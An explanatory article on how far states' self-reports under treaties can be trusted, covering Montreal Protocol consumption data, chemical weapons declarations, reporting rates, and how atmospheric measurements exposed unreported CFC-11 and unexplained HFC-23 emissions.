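# How reliable are states' own reports on treaty compliance and industry data?

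## What treaties make states report, and where the figures come from

A self-report is a statement that a state or a firm makes about its own conduct to a body that did not observe that conduct. Most treaties that regulate industry rely on self-reports. Firms give figures to their government, which sends national totals to the treaty body. The treaty body's permanent staff, called the secretariat, compile these totals into tables that governments use to judge one another's compliance. A declaration is a self-report that a treaty requires in a fixed form, such as a list of plants or a yearly tonnage. Diplomats and lawyers have argued for decades over how much to trust these reports. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, where some proposals would have developers report the computing power and data they use.

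### From the plant to the published table

Suppose a chemical plant makes HCFC-22, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer and is also the raw material for non-stick plastics. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, limits how much of it a country may make and use. Each day the plant manager records a weight from a tank gauge. If the gauge reads 2 per cent low, every figure based on it will be about 2 per cent low, and nobody can detect the error from the paperwork alone.

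At the end of the year, the firm adds up the log and files a return with its government showing how much it sold as refrigerant and how much was turned into plastic. The amount turned into plastic is feedstock, meaning a chemical used up in making another chemical, and the treaty's limits don't cover feedstock. A tonne wrongly reported as feedstock is therefore left out of the total subject to those limits, whether the firm misreported it by mistake or on purpose.

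The return goes to the national authority, the government office that collects data from firms and sends the state's report. For ozone this is usually a small national ozone unit; UNEP's *Handbook on data reporting under the Montreal Protocol* (1998) is a manual for such offices. The unit adds the firm's figures to those of the other producers and importers, but it may not know about them all. It may also subtract feedstock by mistake. The current forms and instructions, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12*, tell states to enter total production without subtracting anything, because the secretariat does that itself. If an official subtracts feedstock first, the secretariat will subtract it again.

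In the last step, the secretariat breaks mixtures down into their ingredients, subtracts the exempted amounts, weights each substance by the damage it does, and adds up the results for each group. Some states send the wrong form, and staff then have to extract the figures from it, which can introduce errors. The published table has a single number for all the HCFCs in that country, so readers can't identify the manager's tonnes within it.

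### How the Montreal Protocol calculates consumption

*Article 7*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, requires each state to report its yearly production, imports and exports of every controlled substance, and separately the amounts destroyed and used as feedstock. States must send these Article 7 data within nine months after the year ends. For the base years used to set later limits, they may send "the best possible estimates" where they have no actual data.

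Nobody measures consumption, which in this treaty is the result of a sum:

consumption = production + imports − exports

production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

Imports and exports for feedstock are also excluded. Destruction counts only if the state used a technology that the parties have approved. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) gives the full rule, including further exclusions such as methyl bromide used to fumigate goods in quarantine or just before shipment.

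Say a country makes 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, uses 300 of them as feedstock and destroys 20. It imports 150 tonnes, 50 of them for feedstock, and exports 200 tonnes for use as refrigerant. Then:

production = 1,000 − 300 − 20 = 680 tonnes

consumption = 680 + (150 − 50) − 200 = 580 tonnes

HCFC-22 has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, relative to 1 for the reference gas CFC-11, so this country's consumption comes to 31.9 "ODP tonnes". If the official instead enters 700 tonnes as total production, having already subtracted the feedstock, the secretariat will subtract the 300 tonnes again. It will then calculate consumption as 280 tonnes, which is less than half the true figure but would not look odd.

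Odd-looking results are often genuine. For example, a country that destroys or exports old stock can have negative consumption, and the published tables contain many negative values. Consumption also differs from emission, since gas put into a refrigerator this year may leak out fifteen years later. Gas inside a refrigerator that crosses a border does not count as an import of gas.

The excluded quantities are very large. All states should have phased out CFCs by 2010 except for exempted uses, but six reported making about 179,000 tonnes in 2024, nearly all for their own feedstock. States reported using about 2.2 million tonnes of all controlled substances as feedstock that year. A zero in the compliance table therefore means that nothing was left after the subtractions, which depend on the same firms' account of where the chemical went.

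### Chemical weapons: schedules and thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires two kinds of declaration. *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) describes both for officials. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons it holds and the plants that made them, and submit a general plan for destroying them. Some entries go back to 1 January 1946. States make most of these declarations only once, but they declare industry activity every year. They report what plants did in the past year within 90 days of its end. For the listed chemicals, they also report the activity they expect in the next year.

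The lists, or schedules, sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them. *Controlled Chemicals*, from the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), gives everyday examples for each schedule. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, revised in 2022, gives the declaration thresholds, the quantities below which a state need not declare an activity.

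| Group | Examples | Threshold for declaring a plant site | What the state gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with few peaceful uses | Ricin; saxitoxin, which laboratories use to calibrate shellfish tests | Separate, stricter rules; a whole state may make at most 1 tonne a year and hold at most 1 tonne | Exact location and a detailed technical description of each facility |
| Schedule 2: precursors and some agents with commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, for mustard gas and for inks | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Quantities made, processed or consumed at each site |
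| Schedule 3: chemicals in wide industrial use | Phosgene, for plastics; triethanolamine, for shampoo | 30 tonnes a year | Name, location, main activities, and output within a range |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Name, location, main activities, and output within a range |

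Strength matters as well as weight. A mixture with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical falls outside the declarations altogether.

Thresholds apply separately to individual sites and to national totals. If the threshold for a Schedule 2 chemical is one tonne a year and a country has three plants that each make 0.6 tonnes, the state declares none of the plants. Their combined output of 1.8 tonnes is above the threshold, so the state must still include it in its national total. The national total can therefore include production that doesn't appear in any site declaration, even when everyone has followed the rules.

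### Germs, fish and policies

The text of the Biological Weapons Convention requires no declarations. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly returns, called confidence-building measures, on high-containment laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. In 1991 they added biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and past weapons work. This commitment is political, not legally binding, and no treaty body is responsible for checking the returns.

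National fisheries offices report their country's catch to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in a yearly questionnaire, broken down by species and sea area. They normally count the fish that boats land, converted back to live weight, so the figures leave out fish that crews throw overboard. Figures for a large trawler may come from the skipper's logbook, while those for thousands of canoes on hundreds of beaches are often estimates scaled up from a sample of landing places.

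Under many environmental treaties, states mainly submit national implementation reports, which describe laws, permits, surveys and policies. Raustiala (2001) compared the practice of ten treaties for UNEP in *Reporting and Review Institutions in 10 Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. A common complaint from secretariats was that reports varied widely in quality and were hard to compare. The reports that governments sent to the 1997 conference of the Convention on Migratory Species ranged from 3 to 30 pages. Such reports are also harder to refute than reported quantities. A figure for gas production can be checked against air samples, but a statement that a ministry has taken steps to protect a wetland can be true and still give the reader very little information.

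### What national law lets a state know

None of the ten treaties Raustiala studied requires firms to report regularly to the treaty body, even though industry sometimes has the best data on ozone-depleting substances. States must report instead, and they can pass on only what they can find out. For private business, that is mostly what their own laws require firms to disclose.

In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires anyone who produces, imports or exports an ozone-depleting substance to report the quantities, and the EPA, the federal environment agency, ties that duty to Article 7. After the Protocol's members added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not deplete the ozone layer, Congress passed a separate statute, the AIM Act of 2020. The EPA's *Hydrofluorocarbon Allowance Allocation and Trading Program (Proposed Rule)* (2024) describes the electronic reports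 that companies file under that act. The trade association Eurovent noted in *Revised reporting obligations on hydrofluorocarbons following the Kigali Amendment* that new treaty forms required the European Union to revise its own reporting regulation. Data newly required by the treaty may therefore go unreported until a member's legislature or ministry has acted.

The chemical weapons rules let each state decide how to collect its data, and the OPCW handbook's guidelines do not prescribe a method. But the handbook lists weak national legislation first among the reasons why one country's declared exports fail to match another's declared imports. If a country's law covers manufacturers but not traders, a trader who imports a Schedule 3 chemical can legally leave it unreported, and the government's declaration will be honest but incomplete.

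### What a secretariat can do with a doubtful figure

The ozone secretariat has no formal power to verify or question the data states send. In Raustiala's account, it usually sends a "request for clarification" when a figure looks anomalous or conflicts with the findings of one of the treaty's expert panels, and states generally answer. Cases that touch on compliance go to a committee of ten government representatives, which meets twice a year.

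The replies can change the reported figures a great deal. Mozambique first reported HFC consumption for 2024 equivalent to 1,184,182 tonnes of carbon dioxide, far above its limit of 655,255, and later corrected this to 652,110. Eritrea's figure moved from 17 tonnes above its limit to 4 tonnes below. The Ozone Secretariat lists both corrections without giving reasons. Both may be sound, but a reader of the table cannot tell whether officials found a real mistake or changed the figure to meet the limit, and the secretariat sends no inspectors to check.

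OPCW inspectors visit a selection of declared plants. When a declaration looks wrong, the OPCW's secretariat first writes to the state, which should give at least an initial response within 90 days. If the doubtful entry makes it unclear whether a plant is open to inspection, the secretariat sends a reminder after 60 days. If the state still has not replied after 90 days, the secretariat informs the Executive Council, the smaller body of governments that oversees its work.

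### Correctness, completeness and the kinds of error

Nuclear inspectors have long distinguished between the correctness of a declaration, meaning whether what the state reports is true, and its completeness, meaning whether the state has reported everything it should. An inspector can test correctness by going to a declared plant and weighing what is there. Completeness is much harder to test because the evidence lies at sites the state has not declared. Reporting thresholds make it harder still, since when a plant drops off a state's yearly list, the OPCW secretariat cannot tell whether output fell below the threshold or the state forgot to declare the plant.

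Errors come in five kinds, and they damage the two qualities differently.

Reporting is incomplete when anything is *missing*, from a whole return to a single cell. A blank cell might mean zero or that nobody knows the figure, so ozone officials now ask states to enter a zero when they mean zero.

Late reports leave the record incomplete for a time. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state that hasn't submitted its yearly report is in breach until the data arrive, according to an Ozone Secretariat document on the 2024 figures. States can meet the deadline by sending provisional numbers, a practice another Ozone Secretariat document calls a "significant and growing issue".

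A *wrongly defined* figure is a true quantity reported under the wrong heading. For example, Sri Lanka reported 34 ODP tonnes of methyl bromide consumption for 2024, against a limit of zero. The gas turned out to be for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which the consumption formula excludes, so the figure became zero.

*Mismeasured* figures come from faulty gauges, small samples and copying errors. Belize's recorded HFC consumption for 2021 was 1,137,903 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 73,601 in 2020 and 121,648 in 2022. Belize has asked to replace the 2021 figure with 112,035. The error looks like a stray digit, though the published table gives no cause.

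*False* figures are those that the reporter knows to be untrue. They count as deliberate misreporting, as do knowing omissions. The other four kinds can all arise from a capacity deficit: too few staff, gaps in the law, or a lack of money or instruments. Deliberate misreporting is seldom distinguishable from error on paper, since a firm that reports refrigerant as feedstock to escape a limit files the same form as a firm that misread the instructions.

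Honest mistakes can therefore make serious violations harder to detect. Tanzman and Kellman warn that if many states file late or inaccurate declarations, evidence of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise" of technical ones.

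## Missing, late and incomplete national reports

The easiest thing to check about a state's report is whether it arrived. A secretariat can see from its own files which states have reported, when they did so and how many boxes they left empty, so it does not have to take the states' word for this.

### Two reviews for the US Congress

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, examined eight environmental treaties in *International Agreements Are Not Well Monitored* (1992). Its staff read the secretariats' summaries and the records of treaty meetings. They also interviewed officials from the secretariats and the US government, but not from any other government.

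Seven of the eight treaties were in force. At least 80 per cent of members had sent their latest reports under the Montreal Protocol, the whaling convention and a protocol on nitrogen oxides. Fewer than 60 per cent had reported under the other four, which cover dumping at sea, pollution from ships, trade in endangered species and tropical timber. Reporting was worst among developing countries, many of which lacked the staff and systems to collect the data.

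Close to half of the reports that reached the Montreal Protocol's secretariat were incomplete. Because some members had sent no report, perhaps only two in five had filed a complete one.

The secretariats had between 4 and 20 staff each, and most had no authority to verify what they received, but their officials believed they knew of any major problem. The State Department, commenting on a draft, objected that the GAO seemed to equate an incomplete report with a failure to comply. The GAO replied that it meant only that gaps in the reports made compliance hard to judge. A small country can comply by ending its CFC imports, for example, and never fill in the form. In some cases, missing reports also kept secretariats from knowing which countries most needed money and technical help.

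Seven years later the GAO returned to the subject in *Literature on the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (1999), a background paper for a panel on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The paper surveyed published work, and the GAO did not check the findings it summarised. It concluded that states were by then sending more complete data, but that accuracy was "often low or unknown". That judgement came from a 1998 book that Raustiala edited with David Victor and Eugene Skolnikoff.

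To know that a figure's accuracy is "low", someone must have compared it with something else, whereas "unknown" means that nobody has. The GAO did not say how much of the data fell under each description.

### Ozone reports today

The Montreal Protocol had 75 members when the GAO first examined it and now has 198. Their reports for 2024 came in as follows, according to a decision of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (2025) and the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026).

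| Date | Members that had reported 2024 data | Share of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 (voluntary early date) | 74 | 37% |
| 30 September 2025 (deadline) | 170 | 86% |
| 31 October 2025 | 194 | 98% |
| July 2026 | 197 (all but Armenia) | 99.5% |

The record has no missing returns for any year up to 2023. By 17 July 2026, more than two months before the deadline, 113 members had reported for 2025.

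Members also fill in their forms more completely than they used to. Eight members left cells blank in their 2024 forms, and all eight later confirmed that they meant zero. Blank cells were much more common before about 2018. The GAO may have counted incompleteness differently in 1992, so the two figures show a clear improvement but not its exact rate.

States named the destination for 99 per cent of the exports they reported for 2024, but the country of origin for only 72 per cent of imports. For the other 28 per cent of imports, the reports don't show which country's export records to compare them with.

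Six countries that had recently accepted the limits on HFCs also missed a six-month deadline for baseline data, the past figures that will be used to calculate their limits. Two of the six, Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia, had seats on the committee that reviews such cases. Their representatives left the room while the other members discussed their cases.

### How the ozone treaty raised its reporting rate

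According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' compliance costs, in 1990 and the Implementation Committee in 1992.

The Fund pays for projects that collect baseline data and strengthen the offices that report it. Experts whose work the GAO surveyed in 1999 credited this money with improving developing countries' reporting. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027–2029, though most of that will go to replacing chemicals rather than to reporting.

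Countries that receive aid also send the Fund a yearly return on their use of the same chemicals. The Fund officially launched an online system for these returns in 2025, and 126 countries had used it for their 2024 data. The Fund's staff told the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee that countries now spot more of their own mistakes before submitting. Staff still struggle to reconcile these returns with the Article 7 data. A refrigerant sold as a mixture may appear under its own name in one and as separate ingredients in the other.

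Publicity is the other main tool. The GAO found in 1992 that most secretariats had at some time circulated lists of members that had not reported, hoping to embarrass them into doing so. Under the Montreal Protocol this now happens every year. Reports are due at the end of September, and the members usually meet a month or so later, when they can name the latecomers in a formal decision. In November 2025 they declared Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and São Tomé and Príncipe to be in breach because their 2024 data were missing. All except Armenia had reported by the following July. The committee then asked Armenia to report by 15 September 2026, and the secretariat promised to send a reminder if it did not.

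States that fail to report have so far faced little more pressure than this. The committee may gather information inside a country if that country invites it, but the secretariat's representative knew of no case in which it had. The members have suspended a state's rights under the treaty only once. In 2025 they cut off North Korea's trade in HCFCs for exceeding its limits, not for failing to report.

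It is hard to tell which measure helped most, because the Fund, the committee and the public lists all date from the treaty's first years and their effects cannot be separated in the reporting record. The evidence for aid is expert opinion, while the evidence for naming latecomers is partly prompt replies like those of 2026, and some of those states would probably have reported anyway. Members still see room for improvement, but at their November 2026 meeting they failed to agree on proposals that covered data reporting, import and export licensing and illegal trade.

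### Late and absent chemical weapons declarations

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention are less punctual. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reports that 76 states declared their 2024 activities by the deadline of 31 March 2025. A year later, 101 had filed, so about three-quarters of those had been on time. For 2025 activities, 72 states met the deadline of 31 March 2026.

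Sixty-two states reported on time for both 2024 and 2025. Fourteen others, among them Colombia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, were on time for 2024 but reported late or not at all for 2025. Another ten were on time only for 2025.

Late reports can be a few days or almost a year overdue. Of the 25 states that missed the 2025 deadline but filed within the year, nine were no more than eight days late, including Belgium, Ireland and Singapore. Turkmenistan and Luxembourg did not file until November. Kuwait's declaration is dated 30 March 2026, 364 days after the deadline, although Kuwait filed its next one on time.

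Delays of a few days hardly affect the OPCW's picture of an industry. States that stay silent are a bigger problem. The convention has 193 members, so 92 had filed nothing for 2024 by March 2026. Many of them may have had no activity above the thresholds. Mongolia and Namibia, for instance, filed nothing for 2024 and then sent declarations for 2025 stating that they had nothing to declare. But a country whose officials had never looked for declarable plants would be just as silent. (Many members of the Biological Weapons Convention also skip their yearly returns.)

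States are much more punctual with their declarations of planned activity at plants handling the more dangerous chemicals. By the end of March 2026, 41 states had filed plans for Schedule 2 and 3 plants for that year, and only two had filed late, each by a few days. Most of these countries have sizeable chemical industries, and probably an office that prepares these declarations every year.

### Reports about laws

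Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to turn the treaty into national law and report the steps it has taken to the OPCW. The OPCW looks for a minimum set of "initial measures", which include definitions, controls on listed chemicals, a duty to report imports and exports, and penalties that also apply to a country's citizens abroad.

According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 members had reported by July 2025 that they had a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and 130 had one covering all the initial measures. The other 27 members had either reported having no such law or not reported.

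These totals are partly based on older information. The OPCW sends every member a questionnaire each year, and 136 replied in 2025, the second-highest number ever. For the other 57, staff generally reused the information from the previous report. Only nine of the 27 states without a reported law answered. Although 192 members have formally designated a national authority, many of these authorities did not answer the questionnaire about their own country's laws.

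Some governments reported less legislation than in earlier years. When OPCW staff asked why, several amended their answers. The OPCW attributes part of the problem to poor record-keeping, and some states mentioned staff turnover. An official who takes over the questionnaire without the earlier records may not know which laws are in force.

A report about a law is easier for outsiders to check than a report about tonnage, because they can read the law. In 159 cases, members have sent the OPCW the text of some or all of their measures, and its lawyers can compare these with the treaty. But the lawyers cannot learn from a statute whether customs officers know the listed chemicals or whether anyone has ever been fined. The GAO similarly wrote in 1999 that passing a law does not ensure that a country will keep its commitment under an environmental treaty.

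UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, has the same weakness on a wider scale. It obliges every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, and calls on governments to report on these laws. A Council committee compiles tables of each country's legal and enforcement measures, largely from information that governments supply.

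Such reports may still do some good. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), the political scientists Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons studied the reports that states send to the UN Committee against Torture, which reviews them. They found that this process was associated with less widespread torture, and argued that it works through domestic politics. Local groups write rival "shadow reports", newspapers cover the review and legislators take up the subject. Creamer and Simmons did not measure how truthful the reports were, but on their account even a flattering report could be useful, because it gives a government's critics something specific to dispute.

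### Complete forms with wrong figures

A report counts towards the reporting rate even if its figures are wrong, so the rate can rise to 100 per cent without the data becoming more accurate. Zambia, for example, filed ozone data showing HFC consumption equivalent to 857,857 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of 699,513, and the other members declared it in breach. Zambian officials then reviewed their figures and found that they had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and again as separate ingredients. They corrected the data after checking them against customs records, and the new total was within the limit.

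Zambia's mistake made the country look worse than it was, so the government had good reason to look for it. A mistake that brought a country under its limit would not attract the same attention. The committee mainly examines figures that show a breach, so errors in a country's favour are more likely to go uncorrected.

Still, some states do report their own breaches. The case against North Korea rested on its own returns, which showed it above its agreed limits in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Israel reported HCFC consumption of 4.33 ODP tonnes for 2024, against a limit of 1.60, and itself brought the case to the committee. Governments that cared only about appearances would have sent lower numbers. But these admissions are little evidence that the many reports of compliance are accurate, and a state that honestly reports a breach can face a trade suspension it might have avoided by lying.

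Some basic quantities remain unsettled even though the ozone treaty's records are nearly complete. The Ozone Secretariat reported that members at the November 2026 meeting were still discussing why countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, do not match the amount scientists observe in the atmosphere.

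## Atmospheric measurements compared with Montreal Protocol reports

Most gases that the Montreal Protocol controls stay in the air for years or even centuries, and winds spread them around the planet. Scientists can therefore measure how much of a gas the air contains and calculate how much the world must have released, without using any government's figures. This is a top-down estimate. A bottom-up estimate adds up the emissions that firms and governments have reported or experts have calculated. If the top-down figure is much larger, some reports are wrong or the gas has a source that nobody has counted.

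### How a concentration becomes a tonnage

Part of the gas released in a year adds to the amount in the air. The rest replaces gas that natural chemical reactions have destroyed. So:

emissions in a year = yearly change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

A gas's lifetime is the average time a molecule of it survives, so a gas with a lifetime of 100 years loses about 1% of its total every year.

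HFC-23, the greenhouse gas that the treaty's members discussed in November 2026, makes a convenient example. An international network called AGAGE measures it at remote sites, where the air is well mixed. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, analysed the results for the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel. They put the average concentration in 2023 at 36.8 parts per trillion (ppt), 0.97 ppt more than in 2022. Spread through the whole atmosphere, 1 ppt of HFC-23 weighs about 12,400 tonnes. IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations, gives the gas's lifetime as 222 years. Then:

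yearly change = 0.97 × 12,400 ≈ 12,000 tonnes

amount in the air = 36.8 × 12,400 ≈ 456,000 tonnes

amount destroyed = 456,000 ÷ 222 ≈ 2,100 tonnes

emissions ≈ 12,000 + 2,100 = 14,100 tonnes

The panel estimated 14,200 ± 700 tonnes using a more detailed model, which divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes and tracks the gas moving between them.

Most of that total comes from the yearly rise, which AGAGE measures to within 0.04 ppt, or about 500 tonnes. The lifetime matters much less, since a lifetime 20 per cent shorter would raise the total by only about 500 tonnes. Satellite data support the result, with one instrument finding that HFC-23 rose by an average of 1.03 ppt a year between 2012 and 2024, against 1.07 ppt at the ground stations. The difference between the hemispheres also supports it. The northern hemisphere has more of the gas than the southern, as expected if most of it comes from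 northern factories, and the difference has grown and shrunk in step with the emissions estimates.

Emissions estimates are more sensitive to error for CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas that countries have largely stopped making. The air still holds more than 5 million tonnes of it, and natural reactions destroy roughly 100,000 tonnes a year. Because its concentration is falling, scientists estimate emissions by subtracting the measured fall from the amount destroyed, which is large and uncertain. A modest error in the gas's estimated lifetime can therefore change the emissions estimate substantially.

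### How scientists locate a source

Researchers can estimate total world emissions from measurements at remote stations, but to locate the sources they use stations closer to industry, such as Gosan on Jeju Island in South Korea. Readings there usually stay near the background level and jump when the wind brings polluted air. A computer model uses weather records to trace that air's path over the previous days and calculates how strongly emissions from each area along the path would have affected the reading.

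Suppose that on Monday the air crosses only region A, where every 1,000 tonnes of yearly emissions raises the reading by 1 ppt. The reading is 2 ppt above background, so region A emits about 2,000 tonnes a year. On Thursday the air crosses both A and B, and emissions from either region raise the reading by the same 1 ppt per 1,000 tonnes. The reading is now 5 ppt above background. Region A accounts for 2 ppt of this, so region B emits about 3,000 tonnes a year.

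Studies fit a map of emissions to thousands of readings at once. They usually start from a guess about where the emissions are and correct it with the measurements. If wind from an area rarely reaches a station, the measurements can do little to correct the guess for that area. Gosan therefore gives good estimates for eastern China and the Korean peninsula but not for western China.

### CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 for decades to blow insulating foam. Countries reported almost no production after 2006, and the worldwide phase-out took effect in 2010. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but only about half as fast after that.

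Montzka, Dutton, Yu and colleagues described the slowdown in the decline of atmospheric CFC-11 in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, since 2012. They suggested that somebody was making the gas without reporting it.

A change in the winds could explain some of the slowdown. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 high in the atmosphere, so if less of the gas reaches that height, the total falls more slowly even if emissions stay the same. The team's more detailed simulations showed that the true rise in emissions might be as little as half the calculated figure. But the difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which suggested new emissions in the north. And at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had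 begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial chemicals.

The main alternative explanation for the rise in CFC-11 emissions was leakage from old foam. Buildings and refrigerators from before the ban still contain a great deal of CFC-11, known as the bank, and its slow escape does not violate the Protocol. But the bank shrinks every year, so its leaks should decline too. To cause the rise, old foam would have had to start losing gas much faster within a year or two, for example because of a wave of demolition. Montzka and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the increase appeared unrelated to past production.

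*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park, Saito and colleagues, 2019) traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, using readings from Gosan and from the Japanese island of Hateruma. It found that the region had emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Stations elsewhere showed no comparable rise, but they covered only a small part of the world.

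The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to using CFC-11 in foam. *The New York Times* had reported similar admissions from Shandong a few weeks earlier. These interviews established that firms were buying fresh CFC-11 to make new foam, which air samples could not show. However, the interviews could not measure how much the whole industry used.

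China's environment ministry inspected more than a thousand firms in 2018. It reported a few illegal users and producers, with quantities far too small to account for the emissions. It also tightened monitoring of the plants that make carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11.

Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, to about their level before the rise, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (2021) by Montzka, Dutton, Portmann and colleagues. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), by Park, Western, Saito and colleagues, reports that the region's emissions in 2019 were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 average.

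This fall is some of the best evidence against the old-foam explanation, because inspecting factories would not stop foam already in walls from leaking. Park's team also found that eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and of CFC-12, another refrigerant, were higher than expected after 2013 and fell a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions did. Factories that make CFC-11 can release both gases, but old foam would not be expected to. The World Meteorological Organization's *Report on the unexpected emissions of CFC-11* (2021) covers CFC-11, these two gases and the banks.

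The official production figures were therefore far too low. Unreported production was probably well above the extra emissions, since new foam keeps much of its gas for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, by 2020, this production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank of gas not yet released. The range is wide because production is hard to infer from emissions.

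The measurements show that China's declaration was incomplete, but not that the government knowingly sent false data. Illegal workshops do not file returns, so a national authority can accurately add up every return it receives and still wrongly report zero. The measurements also cannot show whether all the gas used in Shandong was made there or some of it was smuggled in.

### HFC-23

The HFC-23 case remains unresolved. Plants that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23 as a by-product, at 1 to 4 tonnes per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement that added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, requires countries to destroy this by-product "to the extent practicable" from 2020, or later for countries that ratified later. Countries must report how much HFC-23 escapes, but reporting how much their plants generated is voluntary.

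*Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), a report by the treaty's technical experts, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, gives the figures for recent years. Countries reported generating 24,376 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023 and emitting 959 tonnes, which would mean that about 96 per cent was not emitted. But atmospheric measurements for the same year imply emissions of 14,200 tonnes.

Montzka and colleagues put the gap for 2023 at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes. This is less than 14,200 minus 959 because they also counted emissions that industrialised countries report under the UN climate treaty, which cover more kinds of source. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the 2026 ozone assessment, the Montreal Protocol's latest major scientific review, estimates emissions of 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, down from a peak of 17,000 in 2018 and 2019.

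A flaw in the method is unlikely to explain the gap, since reports and measurements differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year from 1995 to 2014. For part of that period, a UN scheme paid plants to destroy HFC-23 and verified that they had done so. The gap opened in 2015 and grew to about 15,000 tonnes within four or five years. Over the same years, a few developing countries reported a similarly large increase in the amount they destroyed or used as feedstock.

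Some of the reported destruction certainly happened, although the timing raises doubts about it. In 2023 countries reported destroying or using about 23,000 tonnes, so even if the whole gap were gas that plants had falsely or mistakenly reported as destroyed, they would still have destroyed or used at least 10,000 tonnes. Emissions also fell between 2019 and 2023 while reported production of HCFC-22 rose by 15 per cent, which suggests that controls had improved.

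The technical experts have searched for other sources. They give these estimates, in tonnes a year, using the most recent figures available for each source:

| Source of HFC-23 | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Plants making HCFCs and HFCs, as countries reported for 2024 | 1,003 |
| Plants turning HCFC-22 into the ingredients of non-stick plastics | 100–1,000 |
| Waste and products leaving HCFC-22 plants | 10–1,000 |
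| Fire protection, very cold refrigeration and electronics | 280–300 |
| Other known sources | 133–223 |
| **Total** | **about 1,500–3,500** |

The widest ranges in the table are for sources about which little is known. For example, HCFC-22 plants also produce hydrochloric acid, which can carry traces of HFC-23 to customers hundreds of kilometres away. If the acid contained 0.02 per cent HFC-23 and nobody removed it, about 700 tonnes a year would escape. But even the highest estimates in the table leave roughly 10,000 tonnes unexplained. Deliberate uses of the gas cannot account for all of that, since countries reported consuming only about 2,200 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024.

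Some HFC-23 also forms in the air as other fluorinated gases break down. In 2024 the science panel thought this might produce as much as 430 tonnes a year. Two laboratory studies have since measured the reaction directly, and the panel has cut its upper limit to 215 tonnes. After allowing for this and every other known source, Montzka and colleagues could not explain 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes of emissions in 2023. If all of it came from HCFC-22 plants, they would be releasing roughly half of their by-product HFC-23, not 4 per cent.

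### Where the missing HFC-23 comes from

Measurements from regional stations explain part of the discrepancy. The table compares the science panel's estimates with national reports. Figures are in tonnes and are for 2023 unless the table gives another year.

| Area | Estimate from air measurements | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 902, for all of China |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | 0 |
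| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | less than 1, for all of Japan |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | about 20 (2022, to the climate treaty) |
| Australia | 25 | 55 (to the climate treaty) |

Emissions from eastern China, as estimated from atmospheric measurements, exceed the national report by about 4,700 tonnes, or 40 per cent of the global gap. Separate measurements at Guangzhou in southern China gave 6,700 ± 3,100 tonnes a year for the same region in 2021–2022, consistent with the Gosan results. North Korea's report agrees with the measurements. Australia seems to have reported more than it emitted.

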